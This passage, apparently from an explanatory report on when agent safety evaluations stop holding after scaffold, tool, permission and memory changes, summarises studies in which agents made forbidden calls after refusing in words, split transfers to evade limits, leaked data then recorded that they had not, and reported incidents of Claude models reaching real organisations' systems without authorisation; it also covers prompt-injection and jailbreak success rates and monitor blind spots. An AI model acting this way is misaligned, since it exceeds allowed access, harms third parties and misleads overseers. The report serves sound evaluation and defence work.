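| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 | −4.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 | +3.3 |
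| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 | +1.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 | no data |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 | +18.8 |
| All models | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 | +0.4 |

Before collecting the data, Gringras decided to treat a pooled change of less than 2 points in either direction as no practical difference. ReAct and the critic met that criterion, but map-reduce clearly did not, producing about one extra unsafe answer for every 14 questions.

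Much of the map-reduce loss comes from the way the scaffold divides a question. Suppose a BBQ question describes two people, asks which of them forgot an appointment, and offers each person and "can't be determined" as answers. The splitting step might produce a part such as "find the relevant information in the passage" and send it to a worker, a separate call that receives neither the full question nor the three options. The final call receives both, but it also receives the workers' answers, which may already name one of the two people. Gringras logged what each call received and found answer options in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step, but in only zero, three and five of the inputs to the first, second and third workers. Under map-reduce, DeepSeek's rate of stereotyped answers to BBQ questions with no determinable answer rose from 2.7% to 28.9%.

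He then put the options back into every worker's prompt and ran 200 of the questions again. Opus gave 189 safe answers when asked directly, 157 under map-reduce, and 186 with the options restored. Three other models recovered between 40% and 66% of their loss. Llama 4 fell from 158 to 143 under map-reduce and recovered nothing. Missing options therefore explain only part of the effect, and even that part is uncertain because restoring them also changed the workers' instructions. Longer reasoning does not seem to be the cause, since scores moved by between −0.4 and +5.5 points when the models reasoned at length over the whole question.

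The prompts inside a scaffold can also affect benchmark scores. Gringras tested chains of four calls that differed only in their instructions. Chains with minimal instructions changed each model's BBQ score by less than 4 points. Chains that told the model to look aggressively for bias lowered all six models' scores, by 2.3 points for Opus and 22 for Mistral. Much of the loss came from models answering "can't be determined" when the passage contained the answer. Aggressive instructions to look for misconceptions raised every model's TruthfulQA score. These comparisons are descriptive, but they suggest that editing a prompt inside the scaffold can change scores as much as adding calls.

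The sycophancy results are the hardest to explain. Under map-reduce, the share of answers in which Opus resisted the user's opinion fell from 49.0% to 32.2%, while Llama 4's share rose from 11.0% to 29.8%. One possible reason is that the splitting step sometimes copies the user's politics or values into the smaller questions. This happened in about half of Opus's cases and a quarter of Llama 4's, and both models agreed with the user more often when it did. Gringras found this pattern after the fact and doesn't treat it as proof of a cause.

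Changing the format of the questions also changes scores, even when the scaffold stays the same. He gave five models matched questions in multiple-choice and open-ended form. The open-ended versions scored 4.8 points higher on BBQ, 5.7 higher on TruthfulQA and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on MMLU, a general knowledge test used for comparison. On sycophancy, GPT-5.2 ranked first in multiple choice and Opus ranked first in open-ended form. A program extracted the multiple-choice answers, but another language model judged the open-ended ones, so the gaps reflect differences in scoring as well as in the answers. The choice of scorer can matter a lot. On one measure of DeepSeek's refusals, the model judge showed a rise of 3.6 points, while a keyword-based scorer would have shown a fall of 14.2.

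Gringras says that anyone who runs these benchmarks through the map-reduce scaffold will see the drop in scores, but that the drop is not straightforward evidence of worse alignment. The scaffold may only be spoiling a multiple-choice test by losing the answer options. A customer-service agent has no answer options, but it could lose something equivalent if a scaffold asked one worker to calculate the refund due on a kettle and left out the policy passage that forbids refunds on opened goods. A developer can check for this by logging what each call receives before and after a change, which takes far less work than a full safety test.

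The study has several limits as evidence about agents. Gringras measured bias, truthfulness, sycophancy and excessive refusal as stand-ins for more serious harms, which he did not test. ReAct's tools were a calculator, a scratchpad and a search over the prompt. None of them could act on the outside world, so ReAct's near-zero effect may not hold for an agent that can pay refunds. Gringras also built the test software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested, and this could have favored Opus in ways that are hard to detect. When Opus is excluded, the map-reduce loss shrinks from 7.3 to 5.6 points.

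### Averages, rankings and single models

*SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) measured what agents do to files and data, which is closer to the harm that worries the retailer. In one task, a user asks a coding agent to clear out one project's old files. The agent can use a slower tool that moves only those files or a quicker one that deletes a storage area shared with other projects. Opus 4.6 used the slower tool and DeepSeek-R1 used the quicker one.

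Their main measure is the harmful safety-violation rate, which is the share of runs that contain a violation, excluding "incapable" runs. A run is incapable if the agent made no useful progress or refused although it had a safe way to do the task. They ran 13 models on 100 tasks with three scaffolds: a hand-written ReAct loop, LangGraph and Pi. The average rate was 70.5% with the hand-written loop, 67.8% with LangGraph and 68.0% with Pi. The models ranked in much the same order with each scaffold, with correlations between 0.83 and 0.89. The share of incapable runs roughly doubled, from 11.3% with the hand-written loop to 22.1% with LangGraph and 20.9% with Pi.

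The rates for individual models changed much more. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 60.7% with the hand-written loop to 39.2% with Pi, and this 21.5-point drop is nearly three times the standard error of the difference. The counts in the table below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Model and scaffold | Incapable runs | Harmful runs | Safe runs | Harmful rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, hand-written loop | 11 | 54 | 35 | 60.7% |
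| GPT-5.4, Pi | 26 | 29 | 45 | 39.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, hand-written loop | 4 | 76 | 20 | 79.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1, Pi | 50 | 40 | 10 | 80.0% |
| Ling-flash-2.0, hand-written loop | 20 | 59 | 21 | 73.8% |
| Ling-flash-2.0, Pi | 44 | 46 | 10 | 82.1% |

Hu and colleagues have good reason to exclude incapable runs from their rate, since a model could otherwise look safe by failing. By this measure, DeepSeek-R1's rate hardly changes between scaffolds, although it does harm in 76 of 100 runs with one and 40 with the other. Ling-flash-2.0's rate goes up with Pi, although it does harm in fewer runs. But a company that promises few harmful incidents per thousand customers needs the rate over all runs. Averaged across the 13 models, that rate fell from about 62% to 53%, while the rate that excludes incapable runs held steady. Whether a result carries over can thus depend on how the safety claim defines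 its rate.

Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *HarnessRisk*, found larger differences. Their 128 cases each combine an ordinary task with a hostile instruction hidden in something the agent reads, such as a web page or a setup guide. They report attack success, the share of runs in which the hidden instruction achieves its aim, and utility, the share in which the agent completes the user's task. They tested 14 pairs of model and scaffold, repeating each case three times. Four of the models ran on all three scaffolds, with these attack success rates:

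| Model | OpenClaw | Nanobot | Hermes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 37.3% | 65.4% |
| GLM-5.2 | 54.7% | 12.6% | 23.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 80.9% | 55.2% | 65.6% |
| MiniMax M3 | 31.2% | 26.8% | 14.8% |
| Average | 55% | 33% | 42% |

Both the average and part of the ranking change with the scaffold here. GLM-5.2 is the safest of the four on Nanobot, while MiniMax M3 is the safest on the other two. GLM-5.2 completed over 90% of its tasks on every scaffold, so it did not become safer on Nanobot by failing more tasks. In one case it released login credentials on OpenClaw but rejected the corresponding request on Nanobot. Bai and colleagues suggest that the scaffolds differ in how they show the model where a text came from and what the user has authorized, but they say single cases can't establish the cause.

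These results fit together if one splits a model's score into four parts:

score = overall average + effect of the model + effect of the scaffold + effect of that particular pairing

Pairing effects cancel out across all the models, so the average can stay the same even when every model's score changes. In Gringras's sycophancy results, map-reduce changed the average by only 0.4 points, but the pairing effect was about −17 points for Opus and +18 for Llama 4. Models keep their ranking as long as the differences between them are larger than the pairing effects, which was largely true in SABER. Results from another scaffold can therefore be of some use to a buyer choosing between models. But a certification covers one model in one configuration, so the whole pairing effect matters.

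The average itself changed more in HarnessRisk, probably because the researchers changed more of the scaffold. Hu and colleagues kept the workspaces the same and replaced the loop that runs the model. OpenClaw, Nanobot and Hermes are complete products that handle tools, permissions and stored information differently. The type of attack may also matter, because hidden instructions test how a scaffold presents untrusted text, and a hazard in an ordinary cleanup task may not.

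Gringras calculates that the type of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in outcomes, against 15.1% for the choice of benchmark, but the scaffold figure measures an average effect, in which opposite changes cancel. When he compared answers to the same question with and without a scaffold, 14.8% of the pairs differed in whether the answer counted as safe. On a set of factual questions about AI, map-reduce switched 30.9% of the results between right and wrong but changed the overall score by less than a point.

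Tests that use only plain requests can also miss a change that a determined attacker would find. *Do AI-for-Science Agents Preserve Model Safety?* (2026) placed the same models in five scaffolds for scientific work. With ordinary harmful requests, some scaffolds made the models comply more often and others made little difference. The researchers then used PAIR, an attack that repeatedly rewrites a request based on the model's replies. It succeeded on 2% of requests to GPT-5.5 alone and on 38% to 60% when the model ran inside a scaffold. A retailer that tests a new scaffold only with polite simulated customers could easily conclude that nothing has changed.

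### Answers about a situation and actions in it

Three of Gringras's four benchmarks are multiple-choice questionnaires. His results for ReAct and the critic therefore show that answers to questions stayed much the same on average. They would show the same about an agent's actions only if a model's answers predict its actions as an agent. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption scaffold-generalization and dispute it.

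They illustrate the difference with two versions of one situation. In the questionnaire version, the model reads that a company will replace it tomorrow and that it could secretly copy itself, and has to say whether it would. In the agent's version, the model reads a stream of office text in which colleagues plan lunch, a document covers fire safety and one email mentions tomorrow's update, but nobody asks about copying. The agent has to notice the moral issue and come up with possible actions itself, whereas the questionnaire supplies both.

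Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young also point out that small changes in wording alter a model's answers. They argue that if a model gives different answers to two descriptions of the same situation, at least one answer must be a false prediction of its behavior. They cite experiments in which models usually refused harmful requests in a chat but often carried out the same requests as agents. In another experiment, standard safety training made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agent tasks.

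The two 2026 benchmarks give some support. Hu and colleagues also ran their models on HarmBench, which measures how often a model complies with openly harmful requests. Opus 4.6 complied 0.6% of the time and GPT-5.4 never did. On the full set of 716 agent tasks, their harmful violation rates were 54.7% and 63.9%. However, the tests differ in more than the scaffold, because the agent tasks are mostly reasonable requests with a hazard in the surroundings. The comparison shows that a good refusal score is weak evidence that a model will avoid careless actions, but it can't separate the effect of the scaffold from the effect of the task.

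Bai and colleagues distinguish more clearly between what an agent says and what it does, because they recorded both in the same runs. On OpenClaw, GLM-5.2 identified a concrete security risk in 92.2% of runs, but the attack still succeeded in 54.7%. So in at least 46.9% of runs, the agent recognized a risk and the attack succeeded anyway. GLM-5.2 would have scored very well on a questionnaire that asked whether the text looked suspicious.

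After a scaffold change, a quiz on refund policy is a poor substitute for testing the retailer's agent in simulated conversations. The quiz can still be useful because it takes little effort to run, and much worse answers probably mean something has gone wrong. If the answers stay the same, though, the retailer has learned little about what the agent will do with the refund tool.

### When a better scaffold makes an agent more capable

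An edit to a prompt or scaffold often invalidates claims that an agent is unable to do something, even though it gives the agent no new permissions, because a good scaffold can make up for skills that the model lacks on its own. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young cite a scaffold that raised success at the Game of 24, a number puzzle, from about 7% to as much as 74%. In another case, on a set of machine-learning competitions, the share of solutions from OpenAI's o1-preview that beat the median human rose from 13.6% to 59.1% with a better scaffold.

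The effect extends to dangerous skills. Wei reports in *The “Bubble” of Risk* that researchers at Princeton University improved an agent's success rate on a set of hacking exercises by more than 40%, using less than $36 of computing. One of their methods retrained the model, so not all such gains come from the surrounding system. But the cost is so low that an assessor should assume someone will try.

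These examples involve older models, and newer ones start from a higher level. SABER's 2026 results suggest that scaffolds still matter, at least for weaker models. Suppose an assessor tested DeepSeek-R1 with the Pi scaffold and saw 40 harmful runs in 100, while half of the runs failed because the agent wasn't capable of the task. If the developer then switched to the hand-written loop, incapable runs would fall to 4 and harmful runs would rise to 76. Many of the runs under Pi had seemed harmless only because the agent failed. A developer could make this switch for ordinary business reasons, see more tasks completed, and never think of it as a safety change.

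Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young note that researchers often treat a capability test with one scaffold as a lower bound, meaning that the model can do at least what the test showed. A claim that an agent cannot do something needs an upper bound. The retailer's claim that the March agent could not pay refunds would have stayed true however much the prompt or the loop improved, because the agent had no way to send a payment. If the retailer had instead argued that its agent was not capable enough to get past the payment service's checks, it would have to test that claim again with every better scaffold, including any an attacker might build.

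## Changes to tools, permissions and the environment

Changing an agent's tools or permissions alters what it can do and may also alter how it behaves, whereas a better scaffold helps it do more with the tools it already has. A company could describe four different edits as "updating the refund tool", and each one undermines different evidence.

| Change | In the retailer's agent | Premise that fails | Claims at risk |
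|---|---|---|---|
| A new tool | The agent gains a refund tool | The agent has no way to pay, and the model reads the same context as in the tests | Inability, immediately; tendency, possibly in every conversation |
| A reworded description | "Pays a refund" becomes "Settles complaints by paying a refund" | The model reads the same context as in the tests | Tendency |
| New behavior behind the same description | Order lookup starts to return a customer's earlier addresses | A given call still does the same thing and returns the same kind of data | Any claim that relied on what the tool did, including enforced limits |
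| Wider permissions or a live environment | The refund limit rises from $500 to $2,000, or test payments become real ones | The agent can reach only what it could reach in the tests | Inability and enforced limits; tendency, if the model reacts to the difference |

### Adding a tool

Once the retailer's agent had the refund tool, the claim that it could not pay anyone was no longer true. A new tool may also change behavior unrelated to what the tool does. *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically* (Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 11 models that accept images as well as text. It compared their responses to harmful requests, such as how to pickpocket the person in a photo, with and without four tools for labeling the image, enlarging it, reading its text and running code on it. None of these tools could carry out the harm, but all 11 models refused less often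 when they had them. The average rate of failing to refuse rose from about 32% to 38%, with increases ranging from 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 to 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo.

The instructions also differed between the two conditions, so the researchers repeated the comparison on five models with much shorter instructions. The tools still raised failures by 3.8 points, compared with 4.2 points with the full instructions.

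If adding a tool changes the agent's behavior only in conversations that call it, the retailer can limit its new tests to those conversations. Takehi and colleagues looked at requests that a model had refused without tools. When the model had tools but called none, it almost never failed to refuse, and failures rose with the number of calls. But the refusals may explain the missing calls, since a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. Repeating the original request just before the final answer cut failures by 7.6%, which suggests that tool results do draw the model's attention away from what the user asked.

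The effect can be much larger when the tool can perform the forbidden action. In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) simulated a bank that limits each transfer to $1,000 and forbids customers to split larger sums. They gave two models the same requests and rules, with and without a transfer tool. Without the tool, Llama 3.1 70B never recommended breaking the rules. With it, the model made or attempted a forbidden transfer in 63% of ordinary cases, and in 85% when the request described the transfer as an internal adjustment. Mistral 7B broke no rules in ordinary cases but broke them in 76% of the "internal adjustment" cases.

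Both models are old, and newer ones may do better. The comparison is also partly between advice and action, because a model without a transfer tool can break the rule only by recommending a transfer. Mistral recommended one in up to 18% of some kinds of text-only request. But a retailer that reused its March results would be making the same comparison, because in March its agent could only talk about refunds.

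### Refusing in words and acting anyway

The March agent presumably told many callers they could not have a refund. To use those refusals as evidence about the April agent, the retailer has to assume that an agent that refuses in words will also refuse in its tool calls.

In *Mind the GAP*, two researchers tested that assumption on six models in February 2026. They built mock tools for six regulated fields, including medicine, finance and law. Each field had seven scenarios with requests for forbidden data, five of which used a jailbreak (wording meant to get around safety training), and two control scenarios with requests for permitted data. The full set came to 17,420 runs. The researchers used fixed rules rather than another language model to record whether the agent attempted a forbidden call and whether its final message was a refusal. The table covers only the requests for forbidden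 data, under the three endings to the system prompt described earlier.

| Model | No forbidden call, neutral prompt | No forbidden call, cautious prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, neutral prompt | Refusal plus forbidden call, prompt encouraging tool use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 80% | 95% | 2% | 4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 31% | 73% | 21% | 28% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 33% | 57% | 4% | 8% |
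| DeepSeek V3.2 | 21% | 38% | 4% | 1% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 30% | 64% | 8% | 9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 23% | 60% | 7% | 8% |

Most of the figures in the last two columns are low, partly because a model that never refuses can't contradict itself. The share of refusals that came with a forbidden call is more informative. With the prompt that encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused 266 times and made a forbidden call in 211 of those runs, or 79%. For Claude, the figure was 7%. Even with the cautious prompt, 219 runs included both a refusal and a forbidden call, and every model had some.

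Some of these agents may have opened the records, realized what they contained and declined to pass them on. The researchers count the call itself as the violation, because the query has already reached the data. That seems harsh for a lookup but would be fair for a refund, because the money would be gone by the time the agent reconsidered.

Claude called no tools in 74% of its runs with the neutral prompt. Among runs with at least one call, all six models avoided forbidden calls only 11% to 24% of the time. A certification based on Claude's 80% would therefore depend on the model rarely using its tools, and an edit that made it use them more often could remove most of its lead over the other models.

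The study compares words and actions within the same run, so it doesn't measure the effect of adding a tool. But it shows that a claim about an agent's actions needs a test that records its tool calls. The choice of grader also matters. *OpenAgentSafety* (2025) found that language model judges often miss unsafe behavior when an agent makes the tool calls that fulfill a request without ever agreeing to it in words.

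### Rewording a tool's description

If the retailer rewrites a tool's description without changing the code or permissions, the agent can do exactly what it could before, so evidence about what it can't do and about enforced limits still applies. But the model chooses between tools by reading their descriptions, and small edits can change that choice a great deal.

Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, offered models two tools that did the same thing and edited the description of one. One edit added a sentence calling the tool the most effective for its purpose and asking the model to use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 then used the edited tool correctly in 78.3% of cases and the original in 10.5%. When the edit instead called the tool "actively maintained", GPT-4.1 used it more than four times as often as the original, while the smaller Qwen2.5-7B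 used it less than twice as often. With several edits combined, both models used the edited tool more than eleven times as often as the original.

Ordinary regression tests could easily miss this. GPT-4.1 used at least one of the tools correctly in 81.0% of cases when the descriptions were identical and in 78.9% after the edit, so a test of task completion would have shown almost no change. The order of the list also matters. With identical descriptions, GPT-4.1 used the first tool in 80.2% of cases and the second in 13.6%.

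These experiments measured agents' preferences and did not measure harm. But the retailer's safety claim may depend on a preference without anyone having noticed. For example, if the agent can offer store credit or pay cash, and it nearly always offered credit in testing, a more enthusiastic description of the cash refund tool could make it favor cash. The original tests would then provide little evidence about the new agent, because they rarely reached the cash option.

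Even without promotional language, a tool's description can affect how often a model calls the tool. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) compared three wordings of one tool's description. On one set of tasks, the small model Phi-4 called the tool in 45%, 92% and 77% of episodes, depending on the wording, while Qwen3-8B's rate ranged only from 81% to 96%. Moving the description into the system prompt changed each model's highest call rate by 24 to 51 percentage points. Larger models may be steadier, but for claims about how an agent tends to behave, it is safest to treat a new description like an edit to the system prompt. Outside suppliers write many of these descriptions, so the retailer would need to compare them automatically with the certified text, as it would its own prompt.

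### New behavior behind the same description

A tool can also change while its description stays the same. The model then has no sign of the change until the tool returns a result, and sometimes not even then. Suppose the supplier improves the order-lookup tool so that it also returns a customer's earlier addresses and staff notes. The March tests were designed for an agent that would see only the current address, so they provide no evidence about how it handles the additional information.

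Changing what a tool returns doesn't always change a model's behavior. Takehi and colleagues replaced a working zoom tool with one that returned the original picture, and the average rate of failed refusals was 34.0% with one and 34.2% with the other. However, the model had already seen that picture, so the replacement tool gave it no new information to leak or instructions to obey. An attacker who controls a tool can choose what it returns, and TechInformed reports that agents often failed to recognize such attacks in tests with a framework called AgentCanary.

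A joint test by the AI safety institutes of Singapore and South Korea, published in June 2026, gives a better idea of how much the tools behind a task can matter. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three unnamed models 12 office and customer-service tasks involving sensitive data. The institutes agreed on the tasks, scoring criteria and judge model, but each built its own tools and simulated users. For example, Singapore's simulated user talked to the agent directly, while Korea's agent had to call a tool to ask the user anything. Each model attempted each task ten times in each environment.

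| Model and tasks | Fully correct runs, Singapore's environment | Fully correct runs, Korea's environment | Fully safe runs, Singapore's environment | Fully safe runs, Korea's environment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, Singapore's tasks | 38.3% | 41.7% | 51.7% | 56.7% |
| B, Singapore's tasks | 58.3% | 35.0% | 100% | 98.3% |
| C, Singapore's tasks | 50.0% | 43.3% | 55.0% | 47.5% |
| A, Korea's tasks | 71.4% | 70.0% | 46.4% | 40.0% |
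| B, Korea's tasks | 74.5% | 66.7% | 60.0% | 52.9% |
| C, Korea's tasks | 65.4% | 50.0% | 36.5% | 38.0% |

Baek and colleagues conclude that results are hard to reproduce in separately built environments. That is clearly true of correctness, where Model B's rate on Singapore's tasks differed by 23 points. Safety rates, however, differed by at most 7.5 points, a gap that chance could easily produce with 50 to 60 runs behind each figure. So some safety evidence may still hold when the tools are rebuilt, at least as an average over several tasks.

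One reason for caution is that agents failed before reaching a risky step more often in Korea's environment than in Singapore's. Depending on the model and tasks, 5% to 19% of the safety criteria never applied in Korea's environment, compared with 3% or less in Singapore's. An improvement could uncover harm that those failures had hidden, as with DeepSeek-R1 in the Pi scaffold.

A change in a tool's behavior can also weaken an enforced limit that nobody has edited. For example, a rule that rejects any amount above 500 is a $500 limit only while the payment service treats the number as dollars. If a new version of the service pays British customers in pounds, the same rule allows payments of up to £500, which is worth more than $500.

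### Wider permissions and live environments

Evidence gathered before an agent gains a tool or permission is of little use in judging how safely the agent will use it, although the evidence may still hold when a company takes tools or permissions away. In Cho and Gupta's refund example, tests on refunds of up to $100 don't support a claim about a $150 refund, even though the tool and the agent's instructions are the same.

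Moving an agent from a simulated environment to a real one is a larger change of the same kind. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that this had happened by accident in some of its own tests. On July 30 it disclosed, in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. It added a fourth incident in September, in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

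In all four cases, the instructions told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the model to the open internet. One outside partner had built all the environments. The models were running without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic adds to its released models, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic believes that none of this would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

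In July the company described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept referring to the real internet as a simulation. In September it withdrew that interpretation and said it had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. By then, its researchers had shown fresh copies of Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, individual tool results from that run. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly recognized evidence that the systems were real in about 1% of its steps.

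The researchers also replayed parts of the run with stronger signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged possible real harm more often but behaved much the same. It abandoned its original route only when it received an explicit message that the system was on the public internet, and even then it looked for a simulated alternative in some replays. Anthropic concluded that the incidents showed biased reasoning and recklessness to differing degrees. Claude Opus 4.7 recognized that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. An internal research model stopped once it realized its mistake, although it carried on in most replays. Anthropic found no attempt at concealment and no goal beyond the assigned task. It has engaged the evaluator METR to investigate independently.

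Here an inability claim ("this agent can't reach anyone outside the test") rested on a premise that was false from the start, because the only barrier was a sentence in the prompt. A program that tried to reach an outside address before each run would probably have caught the error. Written instructions also become less effective as a run goes on. A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of replays when it came right before the next action, but in only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

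The incidents also raise doubts about results from simulations that really are isolated. Anthropic rebuilt the Mythos 5 scenario as a simulation, and Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%, always after stating that the environment was simulated. Because it was in fact simulated, Anthropic is cautious about what this implies for a real system. Baek and colleagues saw a milder case, in which an agent that couldn't open a booking site concluded it was in a demo and invented a reservation. A retailer that tests its agent with obviously fake customers could be measuring how the agent behaves when it treats its actions as having no real consequences.

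Restoring the isolation would not show how a model behaves with real access. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate test in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and the model also took unauthorized actions.

### What a permission gate preserves

A permission gate is a program outside the model that enforces limits such as the $500 cap on refunds. The retailer can test its gate by sending it a list of refund requests, with no model involved, so the test result remains valid after the retailer rewrites the prompt or replaces the model.

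The safety result no longer holds if the gate's rules change or a tool call can bypass the gate. Cho and Gupta add that the permission must still be valid when the action takes place. If someone withdraws permission for a payment after the gate approves it but before the money moves, the approval is out of date.

In *Mind the GAP*, switching on a gate with the neutral prompt reduced the share of runs in which forbidden personal data reached the agent's reply, by 6 percentage points for Claude and up to 31 for GLM. The gate had no detectable effect on how often the models attempted forbidden calls, though the test could have missed an effect smaller than about 10 points. In one run, Claude recognized a jailbreak, decided to "let the access controls handle" permission, and then requested four sets of live credentials. The gate blocked the requests. A company that later loosens its gate can't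 cite a record without completed violations as evidence that the agent is careful, so it should also count blocked attempts.

A check outside the model can still depend on the model. Anthropic tested several monitors on its incidents, and the ones that block actions as they happen caught the behavior reliably. A monitor that reads the model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. Evidence about that kind of monitor may no longer apply when the model changes.

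A gate can also act only on differences it can observe. Zhong and Zhu prove that a gate that decides from its current observations can keep a system safe only if every set of situations it cannot distinguish has one response that is safe in all of them. If the retailer's gate receives the amount of a refund but not the requester's identity, it cannot distinguish a $60 refund to a customer from a $60 refund to an impostor. The only safe response is to refuse both, which makes the tool useless. Zhong and Zhu therefore treat safety and task completion as separate things to certify. Sending the gate the result of an identity check would let it distinguish the two cases.

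Even when the gate works perfectly, an agent can do harm using only actions the gate permits. In an example from Yu and colleagues, a model without tools refused to transfer $2,000 because of the $1,000 limit. With the transfer tool, it sent $1,000 twice. Each transfer was within the limit, but together they broke the rule against splitting transfers. The retailer could block this by capping each customer's daily total, but someone would have to think of adding the cap.

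Much of the harm in the Singapore-Korea test involved no attacker and came from messages the agents were allowed to send, which makes it harder to write a rule against. In one task, a pushy customer with a late delivery asked for the supplier's name and prices, which the company kept confidential. In Singapore's environment, Models A and C handled the delivery question correctly in every run, but none of their runs was fully safe. Model B met every safety criterion. In a refund task, an agent noted that it must not mention the internal risk flags on a customer's account, listed them in its reply to the customer, and then recorded that it had not revealed them.

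A gate that checks only which tool the agent calls would have approved all of this, and the evidence that it blocks unauthorized calls would still have been valid. Claire Lebarz, chief technology officer of the freelancing platform Malt, told TechInformed that the danger "usually lives in the tool-call arguments, not the choice of tool". A fixed rule can check some arguments, such as an amount or a recipient's address, but deciding whether a paragraph gives away a supplier's prices takes judgment. If the retailer uses a second language model for that, its protection again depends on how a model tends to behave, and the retailer has to test that model after changes too.

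## Changes to memory and retrieval sources

Memory changes without anyone deciding to change the agent, whereas adding the retailer's refund tool and editing the system prompt were deliberate. When the agent writes a note after a conversation, its next conversation starts from a slightly different configuration. Retrieval sources change similarly when a colleague rewrites a help page or a web search returns new results. A certification can therefore stop holding even though nobody has edited the agent and its version number is the same.

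The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that safety test results would go out of date for models that keep learning after release. Testing works today, it argues, because developers freeze a model before evaluators examine it, so users get the same model that was tested. If a coding assistant updated its weights whenever a programmer accepted or rejected a suggestion, its test report would gradually stop describing the model in use. A model that learns from user satisfaction could also gradually come to refuse less, even without an attacker, because people who push back against a refusal often have a legitimate reason. The Initiative leaves memory and retrieval out of the argument because they are easier to repair. But an operator has to identify a harmful entry before deleting it, and experiments with memory suggest that this is often hard. The Initiative's argument therefore seems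 to apply to an agent's memory too.

Stored text can undermine old test results in three ways, which need different remedies.

| Cause | In the retailer's agent | Would a reviewer notice it by reading the text? |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful content | A help page explains how to get past the identity check | Usually |
| Harmless content that changes behavior | A note reads "dislikes being asked to confirm" | Often not |
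| Facts that have gone out of date | A note gives an address that the customer has since left | Only by checking current records |

Attackers can also plant text of any of these kinds deliberately.

### Writing, keeping and recalling a memory

A memory affects a conversation only if the agent writes it down, the memory system keeps it, and the scaffold puts it back into the context. The agent's behavior can change at each step.

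Suppose a customer tells the agent to stop asking for confirmation while correcting a delivery note. The agent might record that this customer does not want to confirm changes, and later send a refund to a new bank account without asking. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fisac and colleagues, 2026) tested this pattern. The researchers gave models small coding chores, such as deleting an old to-do file, and had the user object when the model asked for confirmation. The model then wrote a note, which the researchers loaded into a new session with a high-stakes task. Without notes, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 skipped a necessary check in fewer than 1% of episodes. With notes, Sonnet skipped it in 66% to 81% of episodes and Opus in 35% to 58%, depending on the type of task. All the chores involved code, but the notes did about as much harm in everyday tasks.

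The error can arise when the agent writes a note or when it reads one. A model judge rated 93% of 599 notes as broader than the instruction behind them. But when the researchers loaded the raw transcript instead, which can't misstate the instruction, the two models still took unsafe actions in 10% to 60% of episodes. A note's breadth did not consistently predict how unsafe the agent became, so reading the notes can't replace running the agent with them.

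Many memory systems summarize what they keep, and a summary can contain claims that none of the original records support. In an example from *Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026), two emails authorize severance payments of £15,000 and £25,000 for two employees. The system summarizes these as a range for European staff, and the agent then promises a third employee £20,000.

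An agent's memory search can retrieve accurate text in the wrong conversation. In one example, an AI assistant at a medical practice has notes on a diabetic patient. When a second diabetic patient asks about medication, the search finds the first patient's notes, and the assistant copies details from them into its reply.

The effect of memory on such failures is hard to measure because violations can also increase for other reasons. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an email agent on an old Enron mailbox, violations accumulated even for an agent with no memory, because the emails became more sensitive as the company neared collapse. To isolate the effect of memory, they saved a copy of the memory after every 200 interactions and ran the same 40 test messages against each copy. They counted a violation only if the same model answered safely without memory and the unsafe content came from something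 the agent had recalled.

In two simulated offices, memory designs that search a long history had violation rates of about 30% to 50%, while a design that keeps only recent messages mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. These rates overstate the everyday risk because the researchers chose messages that had already caused trouble in a pilot, so the comparison between designs is more useful than the rates themselves. A retailer that replaces a short memory with a searchable archive should expect its old evidence about leaks to no longer apply, even if the archive starts out empty.

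Unrelated notes can also make an agent less safe. In a further test, an agent's own saved workflow would expose a password if the agent followed it without thinking. The researchers surrounded that workflow with up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer notes. Violations increased in all seven combinations of model and platform, and no agent pointed out the problem. With GPT-5.4, the violation rate reached 10% on one platform and 30% on another, but that is a difference of only four tasks out of 20.

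### Agents that stopped refusing after harmless work

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) call harmful changes that an agent brings about by improving itself "misevolution". One of their experiments changed only the agent's memory, not the model's weights. A coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B worked through three rounds of SWE-Bench-verified, a set of real software problems, and stored the strategies it learned. The researchers then gave it RedCode-Gen, a set of requests for harmful code.

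| Memory | Refused | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99.4% | 0.6% |
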